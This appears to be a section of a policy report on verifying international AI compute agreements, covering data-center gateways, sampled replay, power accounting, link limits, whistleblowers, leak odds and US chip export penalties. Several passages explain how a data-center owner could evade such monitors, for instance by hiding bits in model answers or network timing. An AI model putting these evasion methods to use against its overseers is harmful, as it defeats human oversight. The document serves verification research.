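More recent designs put the recording equipment outside the chips, so it can be added to existing data centers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway for the cables between a data center and the outside world. Network taps in the gateway copy everything that passes and compute hashes of it. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. A 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative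 had proposed a similar boundary, which it called a "digital perimeter."

Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data. Computers in a closed facility use those data to repeat the recorded work and compare the results. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that the inspectors and the owner each supply computers they trust, then cross-check the results. Rival governments may be unable to agree on a chip that both consider free of hidden functions, and this arrangement would let them use the facility without one.

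The gateway's design similarly accounts for distrust between the owner and the inspectors. A passive splitter divides the light in an optical cable, so the owner can see exactly what the inspectors' equipment sends out. A splitter on the other side lets the inspectors see whether the owner has altered that output. The gateway also overwrites spare fields in the network traffic and evens out its timing, since the owner could use either to hide a message. Both parties help generate the random numbers for this, so neither can hide a message in them.

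The gateway makes it harder to get a trained model out of the building, if the owner has no other channel, such as a hidden radio link. A short result could still get out, and the gateway does not stop anyone from training a model inside. Taps between the servers would give more direct evidence of training, but they would have to handle far more traffic.

### Three hundred checks

Random sampling is what makes replay affordable. If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

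1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of records are false, a sample of 300 chosen at random has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of including at least one false record. The total number of records barely matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so the chance is about the same for a billion records as for a million.

| Share of records that are false | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
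|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

This arithmetic holds only if the owner hands over the hashes before learning which ones the inspectors will choose. Every computation must also leave a record, because inspectors can't sample a record that doesn't exist, and a check must always expose a false record. If checks miss half of the false records, 300 checks have only a 78% chance of finding the 1% cheat.

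Checks can also flag owners who have done nothing wrong. If one in a thousand accurate records fails to replay because of a fault or a missing software version, an innocent owner has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. An agreement would therefore need a procedure for investigating failures before anybody calls them violations.

Inspectors need more checks to find a smaller diversion. The hidden project described earlier took 5,000 H100e out of 500,000. If each record covers the same amount of compute and the project files false records for its share, 1% of records are false and 300 checks will probably find one. Fine-tuning a stolen or unreleased model on a billion tokens would take about a millionth of the site's monthly compute, and inspectors would need about 3 million checks to have a 95% chance of finding it.

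### Can a replay be exact?

Two runs of the same model on the same question can give slightly different numbers because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. An AI chip adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the software or with the number of customer requests the chip processes together.

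If inspectors tolerate these differences, an owner can use them to hide information. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that a model's answers could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. For a site with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, that is about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes the owner controls every answer, but it means the gateway is of limited use without exact replay.

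Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that inference, the running of a finished model, can be replayed exactly. Repeated runs matched to the last bit when they used the same type of chip, software, weights, division of work among chips and number of requests processed together. A few routines were exceptions because the order of their additions depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Of the details the owner has to log, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment.

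Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. In a test of one of the model's attention layers with an input of 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched the chip's. The model had only 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading one. Checking 3,200 answers a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about three server processors, or perhaps 30 if they also had to reproduce the chips' rounding. If the program works on larger models, inspectors would not need a large data center of their own.

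Exact replay would also make it harder to lie about the equipment. If an owner reported the wrong chip or left some requests out of the log, the replay would usually produce different rounding errors from the original run.

Cankaya did not test replaying training, which uses additional routines that can add numbers in a different order each time. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports that it uses repeatable alternatives to these routines for large models with little loss of speed. Without them, inspectors would have to accept approximate matches, and Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might invent results that pass an approximate check without doing the computation. Inspectors are therefore better equipped to check a site that declares only inference than one that declares a permitted training run but may be doing a different one.

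A successful replay confirms what ran but not whether the rules allow it. An owner might describe a piece of training as an ordinary program with an input and an output. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a way to rule this out without revealing confidential information. Inference divides naturally into small, separate jobs, since each answer can come from a fixed model and a modest input, but frontier training doesn't, because each step builds on everything the model has learned so far. Inspectors could therefore check that every job is small and self-contained without deciding what it is for.

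### Accounting for the chips' time

Replay can't expose work that leaves no record, so inspectors would look for it with compute accounting. This compares the declared work with an estimate of everything the chips did, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's records with the material they weigh. Baker and colleagues describe three warning signs: the declared jobs take longer than they should, the chips use more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of power use doesn't match the jobs.

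A power meter seems the obvious instrument, since every operation uses energy and the meter can sit outside the owner's equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested the idea on Nvidia A100s. They found that the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the precision of the numbers. The same electricity could therefore pay for a little expensive computing or a lot of cheap computing. In simplified form, the most that an owner could hide is

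(uncertainty about the declared work's energy + uncertainty about idle power) ÷ (lowest energy per hidden operation),

as long as the hidden work fits into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Even if inspectors know the precision of the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work is 1.16 times what the chip could do at that precision. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may run faster at a lower precision. This limit is cautious because it combines several worst cases. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true maximum for their A100s is probably between these two figures.

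The limit falls to 0.34 if inspectors can rerun the declared work and measure its energy, and to 0.059 with additional assumptions about what kind of work the owner would hide and how much power the chip uses when idle. Both figures require knowing the chip's clock speed, which inspectors can't reliably determine with any deployed method. Without it, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 1.

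Even with the best figure, inspectors could not detect a small project. If 5.9% of the work at a site with 500,000 H100e could go unnoticed, the owner could hide the work of 29,500 H100e, almost six times as many as in the 1% example. Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips and have not extended the result to whole data centers, where chips share power and cooling equipment. For now, power meters are more useful for supporting other evidence than for ruling out hidden work at a site.

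### Limits on the links

An agreement could make some kinds of work impractical instead of having inspectors work out what chips have done. Servers training a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights, while servers answering customers need very little from one another. If inspectors limited the connections between groups of chips, the site could still serve customers but would struggle to train a large model.

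Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the traffic between two servers, each holding two A100s. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while answering text questions averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to training, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second. They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second, which would allow all the inference they tested except the initial loading of the model.

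They also tried to get around the limit with DiLoCo, which trains a model across separate sites that rarely exchange data. It cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining bursts were still easy to see. It is less clear how well a fixed limit would work. At 1 megabyte per second, 10 terabytes would take almost four months to send, while 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours. A method that sent even less data could weaken the limit further.

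Some training might also need little traffic. Reinforcement learning, for instance, consists largely of inference. An owner can also fine-tune a small fraction of a model's weights, or do all the training within one group of chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left these cases for later work. Their monitor was software running on the owner's machines, and they call it trivially easy to fool. An actual agreement would need limits built into equipment that the owner can't change without being detected.

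### A cheat who cannot afford to be caught

None of these tools would catch every violation. Whether that matters depends on what the owner would lose if caught. Shavit assumed in 2023 that the owner would be a covert adversary, a term Aumann and Lindell introduced in cryptography for someone who cheats only if they can avoid being caught. Cankaya argues that this assumption favors the verifier, because a covert adversary fails the first time inspectors catch them, while an open attacker can keep trying until something works.

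Repeated checks make detection likely over a long project. If only 0.01% of records are false, inspectors who make 300 checks a day have a 3% chance of finding a false one on any given day, but a 93% chance over 90 days, after 27,000 checks. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and several kinds of monitoring would each give inspectors another chance to detect it.

The argument is weaker when the cheating is brief, as in the fine-tuning example. An owner can also practice on a copy of the monitoring equipment and cheat only once a method works reliably. One failed check is enough to stop the owner only if inspectors can show that cheating caused it. The owner can blame a fault, and inspectors who have seen many real faults may believe that explanation.

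Inspectors may also detect a run too late. Shavit's calculations are based on catching a run within 30 days of its end, but by then the owner may have copied the weights. A state might hide a project only until it had the model and then accept the consequences. In the simplest model of deterrence, the chance of being caught times the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. With a 95% chance, the penalty must be about 5% larger than the gain, and no available penalty may be that large if a government expects the model to give it a decisive military advantage. Cankaya's assumption is probably right for a company or a cautious state that wants the agreement to last, but it fits a government planning to abandon the agreement much less well.

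### Whose secrets would inspectors see?

A system that can show what a data center computes could also expose model weights, training methods, customers' questions and military work. Hashes solve only part of this problem, because the sampled data still have to enter the replay facility. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting side supply and secure the computers there, while the owner controls the building's connections, limits how much information leaves and supervises the inspectors.

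Such a limit protects a large file much better than a short idea. If hidden leaks from the facility amount to 1 kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years to get out, but a 10,000-character description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. Companies may therefore worry more about losing the methods their rivals most want than about losing model weights.

A zero-knowledge proof would let inspectors verify that a particular computation produced a particular answer without seeing the private inputs. Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, but with sampling the owner has to prove only a few hundred answers. The proof also has to establish what inspectors need to know. Kimpson and colleagues cite work showing that a "hollow" model can pass some proofs of inference with little computing.

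Military data centers are the hardest case. A government could refuse to let foreign equipment near classified work, even if that equipment sent out only hashes. Exempting those sites would protect the secrets but leave their chips available for a forbidden project. Exempting 5% of a country's chips would leave five times the share that the 1% project took uninspected. A compromise might cap the number of exempt chips and limit the connections between them.

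### What exists in late 2026

Researchers have built or tested parts of this system, mostly on a small scale. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Ulyssean made prototypes of physical network taps in 2025, and Amodo did the same in 2026 and also built a device that limits bandwidth.

| Tool | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots on chips | Shavit's design | Firmware and chips that can resist tampering by their owner |
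| Gateway for outside traffic | A software simulation at about 39 megabits per second | A hardware version for links of 100 gigabits per second |
| Taps inside a data center | Physical prototypes | A reliable way to confirm from the traffic that only declared work ran |
| Exact replay | Tests of inference on several types of Nvidia chip | Tests of training and of other makers' chips |
| Power accounting | Measurements on individual A100s | Independent meters, clock readings and results for whole sites |
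| Limits on links | A test with four A100s and a hardware prototype | Tests on large clusters with monitors the owner can't falsify |

The gateway would have to run about 2,600 times faster than its simulation to handle a single 100-gigabit link. Other engineers have already built traffic-cleaning devices for links that fast, so the speedup is less daunting than it sounds. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Making equipment that a hostile government can't defeat will probably take much longer than building a demonstration.

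### Six layers of evidence

Because each tool has gaps, Baker and colleagues recommend combining them. They describe six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips over several months. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors for power and other physical signals. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They think a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

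Security features inside chips would give inspectors the clearest view of what a data center is computing, but they are hard to make secure. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in the technologies it and AMD use to protect computations and establish that a chip is genuine. A flaw in the silicon usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors are easier to replace, which is a good reason to begin with them.

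The technical layers are probably less independent than they look. Taps and power sensors may both depend on the same secure computers to analyze their data, and on the same guards and seals to prevent tampering. A weakness in any of these could defeat both. Evidence from people and from intelligence agencies would fail for different reasons, which makes it valuable even if each source is unreliable.

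Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could eventually become confident in this kind of verification, but that owners will probably be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Exact replay of inference has advanced since then, but verifying training and whole-site accounting remain largely unsolved. Governments could start whistleblower programs and interviews much sooner because they need no new hardware.

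## What can people reveal about a hidden project?

A state that hides a data center must still staff it with people who know what they are building. According to Baker and colleagues, published papers name 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and those lists leave out construction crews and suppliers. Inspectors can question these people, give them a safe way to talk, or notice where they have gone.

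Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include protections for whistleblowers, four include interviews or human intelligence, and only two include monitoring of researchers' employment. Those two are a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and a survey by Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which judges whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective. Aaron Scher worked on both, so they offer less independent support for employment monitoring than two unrelated proposals would.

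### A safe way to talk

An engineer at a secret site can't simply email an inspector, because the employer may control the computer and have a camera in the room. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the prover regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier secures. Everyone would stay for the same amount of time, so that the length of a visit would not reveal who had talked. Inside, employees would use a computer that both sides supervise, but whose screen neither side can see, to read their employer's declarations about their work.

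An engineer who has never heard of a secret project could still help expose it. If the declaration says a team used 5,000 chips for six months and the engineer remembers 2,000, inspectors know where to look next. The prover might send impostors, but the verifier can compare names with publication records and ask questions that only someone in the job could answer.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevents a report, forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, and commit states to offering them asylum. The asylum provision has a precedent in a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with weapons expertise.

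Financial rewards may also encourage people to report a hidden project. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds received a total of $83 million. Such rewards are more awkward between rival states, since a government may see them as paying its citizens to betray it.

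A tip also has to lead to an inspection. Under the draft treaty, a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a formal demand, and officials may search vehicles leaving in the meantime. That is too little time to remove thousands of chips unnoticed. But the treaty's executive council must first approve the demand by consensus, so an accused state with a seat on the council could block it, or delay approval long enough to clear the site.

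### Asking people who did not volunteer

Interviews are meant to catch people who don't intend to report anything. Inspectors can ask team members separately what they worked on, with whom and on which machines, then compare their answers with one another and with the data center's records. A group can rehearse a false story, but the more detailed the story is, the more they all have to remember.

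The draft treaty lets the researcher's home state oversee these interviews to prevent misconduct, but that oversight could make the interviews useless. In early 2003, when United Nations inspectors in Iraq asked to question scientists in private, many scientists insisted on having an official or a tape recorder in the room. The routine visits that Baker and colleagues propose would work better in this respect because nobody would have to ask for privacy.

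Intelligence agencies can recruit sources without the suspected state's consent. Two recent publications agree that these sources will remain valuable, but give reasons to expect that they will become harder to run. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical spying cheap and flood analysts with disinformation. It adds that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where officers will meet their sources. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) warns that phones, cameras and online records are destroying the anonymity that spies need. If so, openly scheduled meetings with inspectors could become more useful than secret meetings.

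### Who has stopped publishing?

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Nobody abroad had followed up the discovery, and the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flyorov concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April.

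The inference was right, but it didn't show how large the project was or where it was. Soviet intelligence had also been receiving reports on the British bomb effort since 1941, so the missing papers supported a warning Moscow already had.

Missing papers would be weaker evidence of a hidden project today because leading AI companies already leave much of their research unpublished. An agreement that banned some research would also make honest scientists stop publishing on it.

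Employment is probably a better sign. Scher and colleagues count about 2,700 contributors to papers from six AI developers and estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. An agency could follow 5,000 people. If a tenth of them changed jobs each year, it would have 500 moves to explain, and most new employers would confirm them by phone. Twenty specialists in large training runs who all left for vaguely described jobs in the same city would stand out.

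A state could avoid detection by leaving its famous researchers where they are and staffing the project with capable graduates nobody is watching. It could also hire through front companies like those in Taiwan. Watching lesser-known people too would quickly make the list long, since about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

### Three secret programs

The historical record shows how these checks do against governments that try hard to keep a secret.

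| Program | People | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States, from 1942 | About 125,000 at its peak | Three years from the public, but hardly at all from Moscow | Soviet spies, then the bombing of Hiroshima |
| Soviet biological weapons, expanded from 1973 | At least 30,000 by most estimates | About 16 years before a senior insider described it | Defectors in 1989 and 1992 |
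| Iraqi nuclear weapons, from 1981 | Several thousand; some estimates exceed 20,000 | About 10 years | A lost war, a defector and inspections |

A leak exposes a hidden project only if it reaches someone who understands the information and wants to act on it. At least five people inside the Manhattan Project passed secrets to the Soviet Union, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Army security officers also handled more than 1,500 leaks of classified information, yet Germany and Japan seem to have learned very little.

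The Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons program through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organization. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, Moscow blamed tainted meat, and outsiders argued about the cause for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, followed in 1992. Outsiders learned how large the program was only from these insiders.

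Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. International inspectors visited its main nuclear center about twice a year and missed the secret work, some of it at the same site. After the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi engineer who had defected described the enrichment equipment, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying some of it away. The inspectors had powers after Iraq's defeat that no ordinary treaty would give them, so the case is weak evidence of how long Iraq could have kept its secret in peacetime.

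The table includes only programs that somebody eventually exposed, so its three cases probably make exposure look more certain and quicker than it is. South Africa's nuclear weapons program comes close to being one that nobody found. It built six bombs with only a few hundred people working on the weapons at any one time. Other governments suspected it, but the world got confirmation only when President F. W. de Klerk announced in 1993 that the country had dismantled them. The table is also biased the other way, because intelligence agencies often keep quiet about what they find, so it would leave out a program that a rival detected early and stopped through private pressure.

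### The chance of a leak

The earlier estimate for a secret training run inside a company covered a single year. For a state project that lasts t years, if each of N people independently has a chance q of giving a rival government usable evidence in any one year, the chance of exposure is

1 − (1 − q)^(N × t).

Choosing q is difficult. If the Manhattan Project averaged 70,000 people over three years, its five known spies amount to one per 42,000 person-years. Biopreparat, with 30,000 people for 16 years, produced one decisive defector in 480,000 person-years. The table compares those rates with a much higher one, 1 in 1,000, for projects that last five years.

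| Staff | q = 1 in 1,000 | Manhattan Project's rate | Biopreparat's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 63% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 21% | 2% |

The historical rates are probably too low for an AI project. Most Manhattan Project workers didn't know what they were making, whereas an engineer who keeps a large training run going knows what it is. If only a tenth of the wartime staff knew enough to be worth recruiting, the rate among them was nearer 1 in 4,000. Also, no agreement offered either program's staff private meetings, rewards and asylum. Even so, 1 in 1,000 is only a target for a whistleblower program, and nobody has shown that one can reach it against a determined state.

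Leaks may also come too late. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 289 days on 10,000 H100s. If each of 200 staff has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of exposing the project, there is only a 15% chance that any of them will expose it in that time.

The formula assumes that each person's risk is independent, which is doubtful because the same security service vets everyone. Suppose there is an even chance that the vetting works so well that nobody talks, and an even chance that it fails and q is 1 in 500. The average risk per person is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance that a staff of 200 exposes the project within five years falls from 63% to 43%. For a staff of 2,000, it falls from almost 100% to 50%. Past a certain size, adding people hardly helps the verifier, because exposure depends on whether the vetting works. Shared risks can also expose a project suddenly, as when a government starts to collapse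 and many insiders look for a way out.

AI agents could weaken the check much more. If they replaced 180 of 200 staff, the five-year chance of exposure would drop from 63% to 10%. If they also shortened the work to two years, the chance of exposure would be 4%. The state could also pick the 20 most loyal people, which would lower q. However, people would still have to build the site. If 100 construction workers and technicians spent a year there and recognized what they were installing, the five-year chance of exposure would rise from 10% to 18%.

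Baker and colleagues suggest training AI agents to refuse to work on a hidden project and to report it, a safeguard that Forethought also proposes against coups. The state would need people to remove that training, and each of them could reveal the project.

### Reprisals, false reports and privacy

Fear of punishment may be the biggest obstacle to people revealing a hidden project. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons. Israeli agents abducted him from Rome, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Asylum would have been little use to him once he was in custody, and it is no use to an engineer who can't leave the country or whose parents can't. Company whistleblowers usually risk their jobs and shares, and those losses are easier to compensate under an agreement.

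False reports can do great damage when the listener wants to believe them. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used the story to argue for the 2003 invasion, and in 2011 he admitted inventing it. Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only after independent confirmation, which removes most of the financial motive for lying but not the political one. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so a state hiding a project could use them up by planting false tips about legitimate sites.

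Employment monitoring affects thousands of researchers whom nobody suspects of wrongdoing. Their own government could use the list of monitored researchers to stop them from emigrating, and rival agencies could use it to choose whom to recruit or threaten. A less intrusive precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists in touch with foreign colleagues by paying for peaceful research. If an agreement put AI researchers out of work, its member governments would have good reason to copy the center, since researchers who have decent jobs and can attend conferences have less reason to join a secret project.

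### Would lie detectors help?

Plan A relies partly on future lie detectors. The polygraph, today's main instrument, records breathing, pulse and sweating, which nervousness can change as easily as lying can. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

A secret project would still be hard to detect with a moderately better device. Suppose inspectors test 5,000 researchers, of whom 20 belong to a secret project, with a device that catches 90% of liars and wrongly flags 5% of honest people. It would flag about 18 liars and 249 honest researchers, or 267 people in total. With no secret project, it would flag about 250, and chance alone could easily account for the difference.

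With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the same test would flag 18 liars and about five honest people, and inspectors could follow up every case. Baker and colleagues agree that more reliable lie detection would strengthen interviews, but they decline to recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. For example, a state could test every employee who met with inspectors to find out whether they had reported anything.

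## Do penalties and licenses deter diversion?

Evidence of diversion, whether it comes from a chip, a data center or an engineer, deters a cheat only if something costly follows. In the simplest model, the threat works when

chance of being caught × penalty > gain.

Suppose a smuggler expects a profit of $50 million and has a 25% chance of being caught, which is Epoch's central estimate of the share of smuggled compute that becomes public. For smuggling to lose money on average, the penalty must exceed $50 million ÷ 0.25, or $200 million. Confiscated profit counts toward that total, so a court that takes the $50 million must also impose a fine of more than $150 million. But exposure doesn't always lead to punishment. If it does only half the time, the chance of punishment is 12.5% and the penalty must exceed $400 million.

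Deterrence depends on how likely smugglers think they are to be caught, and they may underestimate that likelihood. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes messages, now in the court records, from the case over the failed 750-server order. Stanley Yi Zheng allegedly told a partner to delete every mention of China, then added that "no one can hold it as evidence against us."

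The condition fits a state poorly, partly because there may be no available penalty that outweighs a decisive military advantage. Sanctions also mostly hurt people who did not decide to cheat, and a government may expect the finished model to make it strong enough to ignore sanctions.

### What American penalties add up to

In the year to May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology sent illegally to China, by Gerut's count. Settlements with Applied Materials and Cadence account for about $392 million of that, and neither concerned AI chips. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) details both settlements and a later one with the German company Bosch.

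| Company | Goods | Value | Penalty to BIS | Last violation | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | Machines for making chips | $126 million | $252 million | 2022 | February 2026 |
| Cadence | Chip-design tools | $45 million | $95 million, plus $45 million in forfeitures to the Justice Department | Early 2021 | July 2025 |
| Bosch | Sensors and car software | $72 million | $36 million | September 2024 | June 2026 |

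Applied Materials shipped its machines through a Korean subsidiary. Cadence admitted selling to a Chinese military university that used an alias, so its case at least resembles chip smuggling in that the buyer was hidden.

Applied Materials paid a penalty of twice the value of the goods, the legal maximum. With a 25% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is half the goods' value, which outweighs any smaller profit. Bosch reported itself and paid half the value of its goods. At that rate, with the same chance of being caught, the expected penalty outweighs only profits below an eighth of the value. The discount is meant to encourage self-reporting, but a company that would otherwise face the maximum saves money by reporting itself only if it thinks its chance of being caught is above 25%.

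Heavy fines can deter a large company, which has assets to seize and customers to lose, but a pass-through company has few of either. If it holds $5 million when investigators arrive, a fine of $200 million costs it $5 million. The threat of prison therefore has to deter the people who run the company. The 2018 US export-control law allows up to 20 years for a willful violation, but American courts can't imprison a broker who stays in China.

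Punishment is also slow. Applied Materials settled more than three years after its last illegal shipments, and Cadence more than four. David Rybicki, a defense lawyer, told Gerut that most investigations take years to develop. By the time a chip smuggler is punished, the buyer may have used the chips for most of their useful life.

BIS is getting more money for enforcement. Congress gave it an extra $44 million, and the administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which Gerut says would double the export control workforce. But Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth* reports losses among the agency's licensing staff and suggests that processing delays held up H200 sales the White House had already cleared. More investigators raise a smuggler's chance of being caught, but too few licensing officers slow the legal route and so make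 the smuggler's service more valuable.

### Megaspeed on the Entity List

An Entity List designation can be slow even though it needs no trial. The American investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, according to Raj in *Explained*, but the company was not listed until November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia decided not to sell to it.

The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports that these were the first additions to the list since October 2025. The government had held off on listing more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Good evidence against a company does little to deter it if the company can expect diplomatic concerns to keep it off the list.

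Critics also question how much the listing restricts Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that it lacks the designation needed to cover foreign-made goods that use American technology. This matters because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware replies that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and that officials will deny applications from listed companies by default. That seems right for the most advanced chips, but there may be a gap for weaker ones.

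Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the other six listed firms, belongs to Alibaba and had provided financing through a Megaspeed affiliate. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted chips and says it will contest the listing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

A listed company can often continue through a subsidiary with a different name. In September 2025 BIS tried to prevent this by automatically covering firms at least half owned by listed companies, and China responded with limits on rare earths. That November, during a trade truce, BIS suspended the measure in its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). It has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*. Retaliation can therefore make a penalty too damaging for the country imposing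 it.

### The November 2026 rule

The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licenses for high-end AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies in places such as Singapore had been able to buy these chips without a license for more than two years, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Holland & Knight adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates now also need licenses, unless they involve only preapproved organizations.

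American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt in the five countries, but monthly reports must list the buyers, users, products and quantities in each exempt transaction. For everyone else, BIS will decide case by case, considering how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates with American enforcement.

The rule also limits sales to foreign data centers that serve companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A seller needs a license if it knows that a data center gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, and

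12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

By National Law Review's calculation, 334 B200s would also exceed the limit. Linked sites that share work count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's jobs among them. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what products or videos to show people, is exempt if the operator files a report.

Data centers that were already serving such companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license, so nobody can yet measure the rule's effect. One clear advantage of the rule as a deterrent is that it threatens chip sellers, which have valuable assets to lose, while a shell company that rents chips may own nothing. A seller also can't excuse itself by saying that the data center wouldn't identify its customers. However, a seller who receives complete but false ownership papers is probably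 safe from penalties, so sellers have a strong reason to collect documents but less reason to question whether they are accurate.

The United States also puts pressure on foreign governments. The Commerce Department says it may respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations when a country tolerates evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* warns that a country found enabling diversion could lose access to American technology and scare off other investors. Malaysia has more to lose from these consequences than a smuggler has from a fine. In November its trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

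The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority over rented compute. The firm also sees signs of a split within the government, since the announcement describes the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council. A court could decide that Congress still has to act, and an operator who expects that ruling has less reason to comply now.

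The long delay before the rule also did harm. Officials had already drafted license requirements for Malaysia and Thailand by July 2025, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. Sales to Chinese companies' overseas branches also went largely unpoliced for a year until the guidance of May 31, 2026, so those buyers had little need to smuggle. A single anonymous industry source put the chips exported in that time in the hundreds of thousands, according to The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026).

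### Bans, licenses and the black market

A ban creates a penalty for smuggling but can also make smuggling more profitable. Greg Thomas, whose firm monitors the gray market in chips, told Gerut that export controls have made advanced chips so scarce that they are almost irresistible to smugglers. Reported smuggling rose in the spring of 2025, while the United States was blocking exports of the H20. The Financial Times found more than $1 billion in sales of smuggled chips during that period.

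The H20 ban may not have caused the whole increase. Newer Blackwell servers were becoming available, and buyers expected restrictions on Southeast Asia. The H20 is also a poor substitute for those servers in training, so the ban probably mattered most to companies that needed chips to run models.

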